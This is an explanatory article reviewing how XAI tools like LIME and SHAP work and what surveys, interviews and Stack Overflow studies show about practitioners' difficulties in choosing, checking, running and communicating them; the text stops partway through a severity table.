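# Do practitioners trust and understand AI explanations? Survey evidence on difficulties with XAI tools

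## What explanation tools produce and how researchers study their users

Explainable AI (XAI) is a branch of machine learning that develops methods and software to explain why a model produced a particular output. Two of its best-known tools are LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017). For a single prediction, such as the score on a loan application, each tool lists the model's inputs with a number showing how far each one pushed the prediction up or down. This output is called a feature attribution. Data scientists use it to look for faults in a model, learn about their data, and persuade the colleagues who have to approve the model. Other researchers have surveyed, interviewed and tested the people who use these tools. Their results cover both what people say about the tools and what they manage to do with them, which can differ.

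### Readable models and explained models

A trained model is a function that takes in features (age, income, number of late payments) and returns a prediction. Training adjusts the function's internal numbers until its predictions fit past cases, and nothing in that process makes the result readable. A decision tree with five questions is easy to follow. A random forest combines the answers of many such trees, sometimes a thousand, and nobody can keep all of them in mind at once. Deep neural networks are even harder to follow because each layer of calculation feeds the next. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" both for models that are too complicated to understand and for models whose owners keep them secret.

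One response is to build an inherently interpretable model, whose form is restricted from the start so that people can read its decision rule. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compares sixteen such methods on 216 datasets, from linear regression and small decision trees to explainable boosting machines. An explainable boosting machine is a kind of generalized additive model. It adds up separate contributions from the features, and a person can plot each contribution as a curve.

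The other response is to leave the complex model unchanged and compute an explanation after training. LIME and SHAP both produce this kind of explanation, called post-hoc. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which introduced SHAP, Lundberg and Lee (2017) reason that a simple model is its own best explanation. A complex model can't explain itself this way, so the user needs a second, simpler model that approximates it.

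Rudin objects that an explanation that approximates a model must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one case in ten, and the user doesn't know which. Even when the predictions agree, the explanation may reach them from different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in the linear model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that never uses race could have produced the same pattern. The objection is strongest for explanations that approximate a whole model, but it also applies to LIME, which approximates the model only near one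 input.

Whether a model is interpretable depends on more than its type. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) proposes a strict test, which a model passes if a person could use the input and the model's parameters to work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A linear model with thousands of features fails this test, as does a very deep decision tree, and a compact neural network might do better than either.

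Researchers disagree about whether interpretable models are less accurate. Lundberg and Lee assume a trade-off. Rudin calls it a myth for structured data with meaningful features, and reports that on a project to predict electrical grid failures in New York, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The case for interpretable models is harder to make for images and text. In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), including Rudin, prefer interpretable models where they are feasible, but concede that many modern models, including large language models, have no known interpretable version. For those models, developers often have only post-hoc tools.

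### How LIME works

LIME treats the model as a sealed box that it can run as often as it likes. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, demonstrate it on a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". To explain the verdict on one post, LIME goes through these steps:

1. It rewrites the post as a list of words, each marked 1 for present. The classifier itself may work on something far less readable.
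2. It perturbs the post, making thousands of variants that each keep a random selection of the words.
3. It runs the classifier on every variant and records the probability that comes back.
4. It weights each variant by closeness to the original post, using $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$. Here $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight fades.
5. It fits a linear model $g$ to the variants by making the weighted squared error $\sum \pi_x(z)\,(f(z) - g(z'))^2$ as small as it can, where $f$ is the classifier, $z$ a variant and $z'$ the same variant as a list of ones and zeros. A cap on the number of words keeps the result short.

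The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation. For images, LIME follows the same procedure but greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

The newsgroup example shows why people wanted such a tool. The classifier scored 94% on posts held back from training, but LIME's explanation of one post put weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words unrelated to religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned to use message headers, which people could not have detected from its accuracy alone.

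LIME's construction limits what it can explain. Its linear model will fit poorly if the behaviour of the model being explained curves sharply even close to the input. A list of image patches also can't express that a model called a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tone. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the variants of the input and showing users the result. LIME also requires choosing settings, most importantly the width of the neighbourhood, and Moshkovitz and colleagues complain that nobody has spelled out what aspect of an explanation this width should control.

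### How SHAP divides a prediction

SHAP borrows from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value is a rule for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. The features are the players and the prediction is the payout. Write $v(S)$ for the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are known, and $F$ for the set of all features. The share of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

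The bracket is what feature $i$ adds when it joins the features already in $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly those features come before $i$. The formula therefore averages what feature $i$ adds over every order in which the features could be revealed one at a time.

A loan model with two features, income and debt, might produce a score of 50 when given neither, 70 with income alone, 60 with debt alone and 90 with both.

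| Order of revealing | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 70 − 50 = 20 | 90 − 70 = 20 |
| Debt, then income | 90 − 60 = 30 | 60 − 50 = 10 |
| Average | 25 | 15 |

Income gets 25 points and debt gets 15, which add up to the 40-point rise from 50 to 90. Alone, income would have added 20 points and debt 10. The other 10 points appear only when the model has both features, and the Shapley rule splits them evenly. Someone who sees only "income 25, debt 15" can't tell that any of the rise came from the combination.

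Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only additive division with three properties. The shares and the starting value add up to the prediction. A missing feature gets a share of zero. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its share doesn't fall. The exact calculation grows quickly with the number of features, and twenty features already have more than a million subsets, so the software uses approximations. One of them, Kernel SHAP, fits a weighted linear model to perturbed inputs much as LIME does, with weights chosen so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values.

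### What a score does not mean

The applicant's score is 90, and the 25 assigned to income is income's share of the difference between that score and the starting value. The 25 does not measure the effect of withholding income from the model, which would lower the score by 30, to 60.

The starting value is a choice. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that a feature's share is its weight times the gap between this person's value and the average. Suppose a model gives 2 points for every $1,000 of income, and the applicant earns $40,000. For the same model and applicant, income gets +20 against a reference group that averages $30,000 and −10 against one that averages $45,000.

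Shapley values also depend on how the software fills in a feature it treats as unknown. It can use values from other people regardless of what it knows about this person, or only values that are consistent with the known features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two approaches give the same Shapley values when features are independent of one another and different ones otherwise. Features in real data are seldom independent, so two analysts can both run SHAP correctly on the same prediction and get different numbers. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and want authors to report theirs next to the scores.

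The most tempting mistake is to read a score as a cause. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, warns against this in SHAP's documentation. They simulated customers deciding whether to renew a subscription, so they knew the true effect of each factor, then trained a model on the data and ran SHAP on it. The model predicted higher renewal for customers who reported more bugs. In the simulation, reporting a bug had no effect on renewal and encountering one had a slightly negative effect, but people who need the product use it more, report more bugs and renew. Discounts appeared to reduce renewal, although their true effect was slightly positive, because the sales team gave the largest ones to customers who were already less likely to renew. Advertising appeared to increase renewal but had no effect.

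The SHAP scores described the model correctly, and the model predicted well, but the scores would have badly misled a manager who used them to try to increase renewals. The advertising result is more dangerous than the bug result because it looks sensible, whereas the bug result looks odd enough to make someone check it.

### Four questions inside "does it work?"

People may say an explanation works because it is faithful to the model, because the user understands it, because the user trusts the model, or because it helps the user do a job better. An explanation can meet some of these criteria and not others.

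Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. A system that learns to write explanations by imitating human ones may be very plausible with no guarantee of faithfulness, so a user's approval can't show whether an explanation is faithful. Researchers usually check faithfulness with functional metrics, which they compute without human participants. A faithful explanation can still be unhelpful. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe a highlighted mammogram that correctly marks a lesion the radiologist had already found but offers no help with what to do next.

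Researchers distinguish perceived understanding, which is how well people say they understand a model, from how well they actually understand it. They often test actual understanding with forward simulation, in which a person predicts the model's output with the help of explanations. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran this test in four phases. Participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, predicted its output on new cases, studied the same 16 examples with explanations added, and then predicted the same new cases again. Only the study examples had explanations, so the explanations couldn't give away the answers. In a related test, counterfactual simulation, participants saw an input with the model's prediction and then predicted its output for an altered version of that input.

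*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) reports that participants in that study were right 70.7% of the time with no explanation and 81.9% with LIME. The margins of error are about 7 and 9 points, so the ranges overlap and the size of the gain is uncertain. The paper also describes a program trained to do the same task, which reached 94.2% with 16 examples and LIME explanations. This suggests that the explanations held information the participants didn't extract.

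*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies and found that explanations tended to raise people's own sense of understanding but had mixed effects on their tested understanding. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) studied working data scientists and found that few could accurately describe what the explanation tools' plots showed.

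Trust is harder to define. Ribeiro and colleagues separate trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it. Lipton adds that it matters which cases a model gets right, as well as how many. This leads to the idea of calibrated trust, which means relying on a model heavily where it is right and little where it is wrong. Simple measures, such as how often users agree with the model, don't capture this. Suppose a model is right on 80 cases out of 100. One user accepts all 100 predictions, while another accepts 75 of the correct ones and 5 of the wrong ones. The second user agrees with the model only 80% of the time but catches 15 of its 20 errors, while the first catches none. An explanation that only raises agreement may therefore do harm.

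Task performance is the most practical of the four. For a developer, the task might be finding a fault in the data or picking the better of two models. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that studies with people should measure task performance, not only whether users find explanations plausible or satisfying. To separate the tool's effect from the model's, researchers need to compare its users with people who have the same model but no explanation.

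### Kinds of evidence, and whose

Questionnaires are the cheapest way to collect evidence. Respondents select the problems they have had, or rate how far they agree with a statement such as "I understand how the model reached this prediction", often on a scale from 1 to 5. Questionnaires reach many people and show how common an opinion is among those who answered, but not whether it is correct. People who like a tool may also be more willing to answer a questionnaire about it, a bias that Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge in their own survey.

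Interviews reveal reasons and working habits that survey designers would not have thought to include as answer options, but they involve far fewer people. Kaur and colleagues began by interviewing six data scientists at one large technology company and said that six interviews could not produce a complete list of problems.

Developers ask each other questions on forums when something goes wrong. Researchers don't prompt these posts, which often include the actual error message. But forums only capture problems that people notice, so they miss cases where someone misreads a plot without realizing it.

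Researchers can tell whether people have read an explanation correctly only if the task has a known answer. Kaur and colleagues created such a task by deliberately damaging a census dataset. For one in ten of the people who earned more than $50,000, they changed the recorded age to 38, the average. They then gave eleven data scientists the data, a trained model and an explanation tool, and asked about the relationship between age and income. Participants who answered well would notice that the spike at 38 was an artefact. Tasks like this take about an hour of a skilled person's time, so studies that use them tend to have few participants, and an artificial fault may be easier or harder to spot than a natural one. Kaur and colleagues followed up with a survey of 197 data scientists to see how widely their findings applied.

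Here, a practitioner is someone who builds, evaluates or studies models. Doctors, loan officers and members of the public also use explanations, but they have different knowledge and make different decisions. The mix of practitioners varies considerably between studies. Kaur and colleagues studied data scientists and machine learning practitioners. Of the 43 people who answered the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, nine used only inherently interpretable models, so the main results come from the other 34. About 71% of those 34 worked in academia and about 18% (six people) worked in industry.

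## How practitioners choose a method and check its output

In a survey published in July 2026, Moshkovitz and colleagues asked people about a recent project in which they had tried to explain a model. Respondents chose from lists of answers about the project's purpose, the method, the checks and the difficulties. They could tick several answers to each question, so the percentages can add up to more than 100. The main results cover the 34 respondents who had used post-hoc methods. Most of them were academics, so the results reflect university researchers more than data science teams in companies.

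Twenty of the 34 respondents wanted to understand patterns in their data, and twenty wanted to increase trust in the model (58.8% each). Eighteen wanted to debug or improve the model, and only three mentioned complying with regulations. The intended audience included machine learning researchers and practitioners for 61.8% of respondents, experts in other fields for 50%, and non-experts for 29.4%.

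### Picking a method

Feature attribution, the family that includes SHAP and LIME, was by far the most popular kind of explanation, used by 24 of the 34 respondents. But they named 16 different techniques within that family, and 40 across all kinds of explanation.

When Moshkovitz and colleagues asked people why they had picked their method, 52.9% said it was easy to implement or had good documentation, and 47.1% said it was popular. Only 29.4% said that rigorous research and testing backed it, and 23.5% mentioned a friendly interface for the end user. Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that convenience drives the choice more than rigour does. The answers fit that conclusion but don't prove it, because respondents didn't rank their reasons. Someone who ticked "easy to implement" may have first ruled out every method they considered unsound. Popularity can also be a sensible reason, since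 a widely used tool has more people finding its bugs and more colleagues who recognise its plots.

In *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 experts on explainable AI and on certification, in which an independent body confirms that a product meets a standard. The experts said there were many methods and no clear way to judge which one suited a given purpose, so people often chose whatever was easy to implement and gave accessible output. SHAP was common because it is open source and easy to use. The interviewees knew the published criticisms of SHAP and doubted its reliability, which suggests that better information about its flaws would not have changed their choice much.

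For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about fifty people at about thirty organisations. They reported that organisations had no framework for deciding why they wanted an explanation, a step that comes before choosing a method. One research scientist had seen managers promote explainability strongly, and in some places it became a formality. A team that hasn't decided what it wants to find out has little basis other than convenience for choosing a method.

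Researchers, meanwhile, have largely turned to other kinds of explanation. Alongside the survey, Moshkovitz and colleagues classified 617 explainability papers from three large machine learning conferences by what the papers claimed to do. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 true-or-false questions about each paper, and its answers matched their own in 88% of 25 spot checks. Only 18% of the papers were mainly about feature attribution. Another 31% were about concept-based explanations, which describe a prediction through ideas a person would recognise, such as "striped", and 19% were about mechanistic interpretability, which traces a model's internal calculations. A paper could count under more than one topic. In the survey, 29.4% of respondents used concept-based explanations and 11.8% used mechanistic interpretability. A new method was the main contribution of 77% of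 the papers, so the options keep growing.

### Checking the explanation

The survey's question about correctness produced a wide spread of answers.

| How respondents checked that explanations were correct | Respondents (of 34) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compared them with expert knowledge | 15 | 44.1% |
| Ran sanity checks suited to the problem | 13 | 38.2% |
| Used a quantitative metric | 12 | 35.3% |
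| Ran a user study | 4 | 11.8% |
| Did not check, but the explanations matched expectations | 5 | 14.7% |
| Did not check, and were not sure they were correct | 3 | 8.8% |

Eight people, or 23.5%, therefore did no check at all.

Comparing an explanation with expert knowledge is a reasonable way to look for faults in a model, but it is a poor test of the explanation because it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness to the model. In the newsgroup example, LIME put weight on the word "Posting". An expert on religion would have called that explanation wrong, although it accurately described a faulty classifier. The opposite error is harder to catch, because an explanation that misdescribes the model will pass if it lists sensible features. The five respondents who skipped the check because the explanations matched their expectations were informally applying the same test.

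Bhatt and colleagues found that organisations generally treated the judgement of domain experts as the implicit ground truth for explanations. Some had experts review an explanation before any user saw it. Engineers found it more useful when an explanation conflicted with expert judgement, and they used these conflicts to find where the model had picked up an accidental pattern in the data.

Many people would prefer a fixed reference to compare explanations against. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people who explain models that work with text, ten of them in industry. Interviewees commonly had difficulty evaluating explanations. They complained that the field had no agreed metrics or benchmarks for comparing methods, and that human-written explanations, which could serve as a reference, were expensive or didn't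 exist. Some proposed adding human reasons to existing datasets. That would make checks cheaper and easier to repeat, but a person's reasons for labelling a review as negative are not what produced the model's label, so a close match would show only that the explanation is plausible.

### Why don't more people use metrics?

Functional metrics don't depend on what an expert expects. One such test removes the highest-scoring features and measures how much the prediction changes. Only 12 of the 34 respondents used any quantitative metric, although researchers have proposed many. Of the 617 papers counted, 56% claimed to test faithfulness experimentally and 17% proposed a new metric. Only 11% claimed to include a user study, close to the share of survey respondents who ran one.

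Moshkovitz and colleagues write that practitioners ignore the existing metrics because nobody has shown that they matter in real workflows. This is their inference, since the questionnaire covered which checks people had used but not why they had left the others out. The contrast they draw between academics who make metrics and practitioners who don't use them is also shaky, because most of the respondents were academics themselves.

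There are other possible reasons. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) draws on eleven surveys of the field, one of which identified close to a hundred metrics. It reports that different papers use the same name for different calculations and different names for the same property, and that some metrics are defined but have no code. A developer who wants to use a metric may be unable to find out what it measures, or may have to program it from scratch.

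The metrics can also contradict each other. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that two accepted tests of faithfulness can give opposite results for the same explanation, which leaves developers and auditors to choose between them. Moshkovitz and colleagues also describe this problem. Some tests remove features, others retrain the model without them, and others scramble the model's internal numbers to see whether the explanation changes. Each measures a different part of what people mean by faithfulness, and a method can pass one and fail another. A practitioner who has seen this could reasonably give up on metrics even if they consider faithfulness highly relevant to their work.

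Metrics are already the normal way to check explanations that models write in ordinary language. *ExCritique* (Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque, 2026) reports interviews with nine AI researchers and practitioners about checking such explanations. The five who worked at large technology companies said that automated judges are almost always the default for evaluating open-ended text, because projects move quickly and human ratings take too long. The academics were more willing to collect human ratings, and one professor described rating a small subset by hand to compare with the automated scores. Interviewees from both groups found the scores hard to interpret. One wanted the system to explain how it had arrived at a score, and another said he trusted a score when it agreed with his own judgement, which means the check again depends on the expert's expectations.

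Written explanations differ from SHAP scores, and three of the nine had only evaluated similar things, such as translations and summaries. Still, these interviews suggest that practitioners don't simply ignore metrics. They use them when there is too much output to review otherwise, but then can't tell whether a low score reflects a bad explanation or a mistake by the automated judge. Hossain and colleagues built a visual tool that shows the evidence behind each score, and the 16 people who tried it flagged more potential problems than they did with a spreadsheet-style display.

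The certification experts come closest to supporting Moshkovitz and colleagues. Most did not consider existing technical evaluation methods effective, and almost all said explainability can't truly be measured, or at least not without user studies. One said the field now has metrics for explanations and metrics for evaluating those metrics, and thought applied researchers should explicitly advise which method to use for which case.

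### What people found difficult

Moshkovitz and colleagues also asked about difficulties in implementing the methods. They reported answers separately for the nine people who used only interpretable models.

| Difficulty | Post-hoc users (of 34) | Interpretable models only (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing how to check explanation quality | 15 (44.1%) | 3 |
| Understanding the results or explaining them to end users | 15 (44.1%) | 3 |
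| Integrating the method into an existing workflow or system | 13 (38.2%) | 3 |
| Computing resources or data | 10 (29.4%) | 0 |
| Choosing the method's parameters | 9 (26.5%) | 3 |
| Choosing a method | 8 (23.5%) | 1 |
| Finding an easy off-the-shelf implementation | 4 (11.8%) | 0 |

Finding software was the least common complaint, and judging its output was one of the two most common. In a sample this small, the gap between 44.1% and 38.2% is only two people, but the gap between 15 people and 4 is harder to attribute to chance. The larger gap is partly due to how respondents chose their methods, since someone who picks a method because it is easy to implement will seldom complain that they couldn't find an implementation. An available implementation may still be hard to install or incompatible with the rest of a project's software, which is a separate problem.

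"Explanation quality" is a vague phrase. Three of the nine users of interpretable models said they didn't know how to check it, even though their models can be read directly and they had no need to verify that a separate explanation was faithful. They may have meant that they couldn't tell whether the explanation was clear, complete or useful to anyone. Some of the 15 post-hoc users who reported the same difficulty probably meant this too, so the 44.1% figure doesn't measure how many people struggle with faithfulness in particular.

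In *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (2024), Habiba, Habib and colleagues interviewed 14 machine learning practitioners from 11 companies, nine of them German. Seven of the 14 named the lack of standard approaches as a difficulty. A data scientist at a Swiss company that provides AI for online shops said the most significant challenge was "the absence of readily available tools or solutions" and that his team often had to build its own. He was describing explanations for business leaders and regulators, for whom he made custom dashboards. The study found that data scientists could use LIME and Shapley values for technical and legal audiences but had no comparable standard method for end users. This is compatible with the low figure for missing software, because software for computing SHAP scores can be downloaded in minutes. Companies still have to make their own explanations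 if they want customers to understand them. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of studies of working practitioners, likewise reports that people increasingly customise SHAP and LIME explanations to show the features that matter to their stakeholders.

Workflow problems came third, reported by 38.2% of respondents. Moshkovitz and colleagues later write that these respondents "could not integrate explanations into workflows", but the respondents had reported only that they had encountered challenges in doing so. The certification experts said that in most cases explanation methods were not yet part of the standard development process, partly because the added value didn't seem to justify the cost, especially when a client was paying for the project.

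Practitioners complain about computing demands because methods such as LIME may run a model thousands of times to explain a single prediction. This takes little computation for a small classifier but a great deal for a large language model. Dhaini and colleagues heard that explanations took too much memory and arrived too slowly for live use, and that the usual methods become unworkable on the largest models. Three of the 14 people in Habiba and colleagues' study raised resource limits, for example in systems that must process large volumes of data in real time.

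Nine respondents had trouble with parameters. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, had already found similar unease among 22 practitioners at 20 companies. A data scientist in finance told them that LIME gave him very different results depending on the features and on the random seed, which determines the variants of the input that LIME generates. Rerunning LIME with another seed reveals the problem but not which result to believe. He found SHAP more consistent but wasn't sure that was good enough. His caution was reasonable, because SHAP scores can be the same on every run and still depend on the choice of reference group.

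Only eight people said they didn't know which method to choose. If nearly half of respondents chose a method partly because it was popular, many may not have needed to think hard about the alternatives.

### Explaining the results to someone else

The other leading complaint in the survey was that it was challenging "to understand or explain" the results to end users. This wording combines two problems. A respondent who understood a plot but couldn't explain it to a client would choose this option, and one who couldn't understand the plot might too. Moshkovitz and colleagues mostly treat the complaint as a problem of communication, and the interviews suggest that communication is at least a large part of it. In Habiba and colleagues' study, it was the most common difficulty, raised by ten of the 14 people. One called the knowledge gap between developers and users "the biggest gripe in the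 industry". Hong and colleagues had heard a related complaint from model builders, who found it hard to work out what their listeners didn't know.

Some explanations don't address what users want to know. *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020), a study of 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM, matched explanation methods to the questions users might have about an AI system. A list of feature scores for one prediction helps explain why the system made it. A rejected loan applicant may care more about what would have to change for the application to succeed. That calls for a counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change to the input that would alter the prediction. Presenting SHAP scores more clearly doesn't provide this information, because a feature's share of the score is not the effect of changing that feature. Liao and colleagues also noted that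 guides to choosing an explanation algorithm addressed data scientists and sorted methods by criteria such as the stage of development, which is little help to a designer who starts from the user's question.

Some practitioners translate XAI output into simpler terms. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), an interview study in finance, describes a credit scoring model developer who built a "translation layer" for the business unit by manually converting plots into a few verbal categories, such as a linear, inverse or complex relationship between a feature and the score. Another interviewee used large language models to make Shapley values easier to understand. Both approaches probably make the output more readable, but they also add a step where errors can enter. A team that doesn't know how to check the original scores is poorly placed to check a fluent summary of them.

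Companies may also withhold details from their explanations. Nine of the 14 people in Habiba and colleagues' study described a tension between explaining a system and protecting security or privacy. One gave the example of software that detects fraudulent car insurance claims. If the insurer explains in detail why a claim looks fraudulent, fraudsters can learn how to avoid detection. Better visualisation won't solve this problem, because the insurer has a reason to keep its explanation incomplete.

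### Helpful, but good enough?

Despite these difficulties, most survey respondents were positive. Fifteen said the method had helped significantly in achieving their goals and eleven said moderately, together 76.5% of respondents. Five said it had helped slightly, one said it hadn't helped at all, and two chose "not applicable".

Many people benefited from explanations even though many didn't know how to check them. This can make sense for debugging, where an explanation only has to suggest where to look. A developer who sees a high score for "Posting" can delete the message headers and retrain the classifier to test whether the suspicion was right. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the 58.8% who wanted to increase trust. If an explanation makes people trust a model and nobody has checked that the explanation is accurate, the project may meet its goal but leave its users worse off. Moshkovitz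 and colleagues acknowledge selection bias and also warn that earlier research found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

All nine users of interpretable models said their method had helped, seven of them significantly and two moderately. This is what Rudin would predict. Six of the nine said they had chosen their method because rigorous research backed it. But nine people is a very small sample, and all of them had at least three years of experience in machine learning, whereas about a quarter of the post-hoc users had less. Their problems may also have suited simple models, and people who tried an interpretable model and found it too inaccurate would not be in this group.

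Dhaini and colleagues got a much more negative answer when they asked interviewees whether the methods they used were sufficient for their goals. Of 15 people, 11 said no. The interviewees mentioned SHAP (eight people) and LIME (seven) most often, so the tools overlap with those in the survey. But the questions differed, and a respondent could truthfully say that a method helps moderately and is still insufficient. The interviewees also worked mainly in industry, and all of them worked with text. The two results are compatible if practitioners find explanations useful but want considerably more from them.

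### When an explanation has to count as evidence

Explanations that are useful but possibly wrong are less acceptable in certification. The experts whom Fresz and colleagues interviewed had seen explanation methods succeed during development. The methods exposed errors in an image application in one project and revealed bias in a text-processing system in another. Other projects failed because the explanations were too complex for their users, or because the methods couldn't detect frequency patterns in time-series data.

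The experts disagreed about what this record means for certification. Some expected explanations to play a minor part, since they thought the methods were not robust or comprehensive enough and regulators could set performance thresholds instead. Others, especially those who had used the methods successfully, argued that certification should include anything that finds defects early. They still considered an explanation one small piece of evidence, alongside testing and human inspection.

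Two of the experts pointed to a gap in the certification procedure. Certifiers currently check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the requirements of a standard, and they assume the evidence is correct. A manufacturer who submits SHAP plots could unintentionally provide incorrect evidence, because the plots may misrepresent the model. Either the manufacturer would have to guarantee that its explanations are correct, which Fresz and colleagues consider hardly possible at present, or the certifier would have to examine how the manufacturer produced them, which takes expertise in both AI and explanation methods. One of the two experts saw a real role for explanations in certification only once someone can give such guarantees.

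## Getting explanation tools to run: forum questions and survey answers

Many respondents to the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues had trouble fitting a method into their workflow, but they weren't asked what had gone wrong. Forum posts usually describe the failure. *From Questions to Insights* (Roy, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) sorts 663 questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, into seven kinds of problem. It also reports a survey of 52 practitioners about the same seven kinds.

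The forum questions came from a July 2024 copy of the site. Roy and colleagues searched it for nine tags, including "SHAP" and "LIME", and most of the questions they kept were about those two tools. Two people labelled the questions separately. After practising on 50 and discussing their differences, they reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 on the rest, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

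### What goes wrong

The largest group, model integration, covers cases where the explanation tool works but doesn't fit the user's model or the program around it. One user couldn't get SHAP to work with a text classifier.

Compatibility problems arise when a tool can't handle a particular model, library or piece of hardware. One user had built a stacked classifier, which passes the predictions of several models to a final model that combines them. SHAP's TreeExplainer, a fast version of SHAP for tree-based models, returned an error that this type of model was not yet supported. Kernel SHAP needs only a model's predictions, so it could in principle have explained the same classifier, but more slowly. Someone else might have classified this case as an integration problem, so the two groups' combined share, 51% of the questions, is more dependable than either share alone.

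In the plotting group, one user's SHAP plot came out entirely grey when it should have been red and blue. Installation problems included SHAP failing to install in a Jupyter notebook, a document that combines code with its results. Other users installed SHAP but then ran into conflicts with NumPy, the numerical library it depends on.

The performance category is meant to cover speed and memory problems, such as slow calculations in DeepExplainer, SHAP's version for neural networks. But Roy and colleagues also included missing LIME scores and mismatched probabilities, so the category's share probably overstates how often people complained about slow tools.

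Data transformation is the smallest group. One user had a model that chose among several classes, and wanted to merge the separate sets of scores that SHAP returned for each class into one. No way of doing this is obviously right, because the same feature can raise the model's score for one class and lower it for another.

The last group is disagreement, where methods such as LIME and SHAP rank the features differently for the same model. Roy and colleagues reproduce one example, titled "Shouldn't the variables ranking be the same for MLP and RF?" It is a doubtful case because it compares two different models, a neural network and a random forest. They may use the features differently, so both rankings could be right.

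| Problem | Questions | Share | With an accepted answer | With no answer | Median wait for accepted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model integration | 206 | 31.07% | 26.21% | 49.51% | 13.3 hours |
| Plotting | 199 | 30.01% | 39.70% | 35.68% | 8.7 hours |
| Compatibility | 135 | 20.36% | 20.59% | 40.59% | 6.7 hours |
| Installation | 54 | 8.14% | 24.07% | 35.19% | 35.2 hours |
| Performance | 45 | 6.78% | 28.89% | 44.44% | 3.2 hours |
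| Disagreement | 14 | 2.11% | 35.71% | 21.43% | 7.5 hours |
| Data transformation | 10 | 1.50% | 10.00% | 70.00% | not reported |

### Which questions get solved?

Only about 29% of the 663 questions had an accepted answer, which is one that the asker has marked as solving the problem. Roy and colleagues treat a low rate of accepted answers and a long wait as signs of a severe problem. They can also mean that few people on the site know the answer, that the question was unclear, or that the asker never came back to accept an answer.

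Plotting questions did best, probably because an answer is often a line or two of code and the user can see at once whether it worked. Integration questions did much worse, and nearly half received no answer. Someone with a custom model may need help from a person who understands both that kind of model and the explanation tool. The waiting times are less reliable than the rates because they cover only questions with an accepted answer. The 35-hour median for installation comes from 13 questions, and the figure for disagreement comes from five.

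A second study, *Exploring the black box* (Sayyadnejad, Asgari and colleagues, 2025), found a similar rate. It analysed 999 questions posted up to 2023 on Stack Overflow and two related forums, for data science and artificial intelligence. Of these, 72.7% had no accepted answer, compared with 61% in an earlier study of machine learning questions in general. The median wait was 20.2 hours, compared with 3.8 hours in the earlier study. Questions about library versions most often lacked an accepted answer (94.12%), but that is only 16 of 17 questions in the hand-sorted sample. The second study is only a partial check on the first because both datasets include Stack Overflow questions tagged with SHAP or LIME.

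Among LIME questions, 47% were about getting LIME to work with a particular model, and 85% had no accepted answer. SHAP questions were more varied, with about 26% on errors and installation, 19% on plots, and 17% on how SHAP values are calculated or what they mean.

Questions about what the output means are hard to find in Roy and colleagues' results because none of their seven categories is for them. They cite a question about interpreting a SHAP plot as a plotting problem. Sayyadnejad and colleagues had a category for interpreting features, which held 20% of their questions. One person asked how SHAP calculates its starting value, and another asked why a model's built-in importance score for a feature differed from SHAP's. Their plotting category held 14%, and the largest part of it was about styling, such as font sizes or colours that show up on a dark background. The 30% in Roy and colleagues'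 plotting category is therefore a poor guide to how many people misread plots.

### Rare on the forum, worst in the survey

Roy and colleagues asked 52 survey respondents which problem most affected their use of the tools, and 19 (36.54%) chose disagreement between methods. Ten chose model integration, six chose installation and three chose plotting. On the forum, 2.11% of questions were about disagreement and 30.01% were about plotting. Roy and colleagues call disagreement one of the most prevalent problems in their abstract, which doesn't match their count of forum questions.

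Respondents also rated the severity of each problem, and the order depends on where one draws the line.

| Problem | Extremely severe (of 52) | Highly or extremely severe | At least moderately severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 22 | 25 | 38 |
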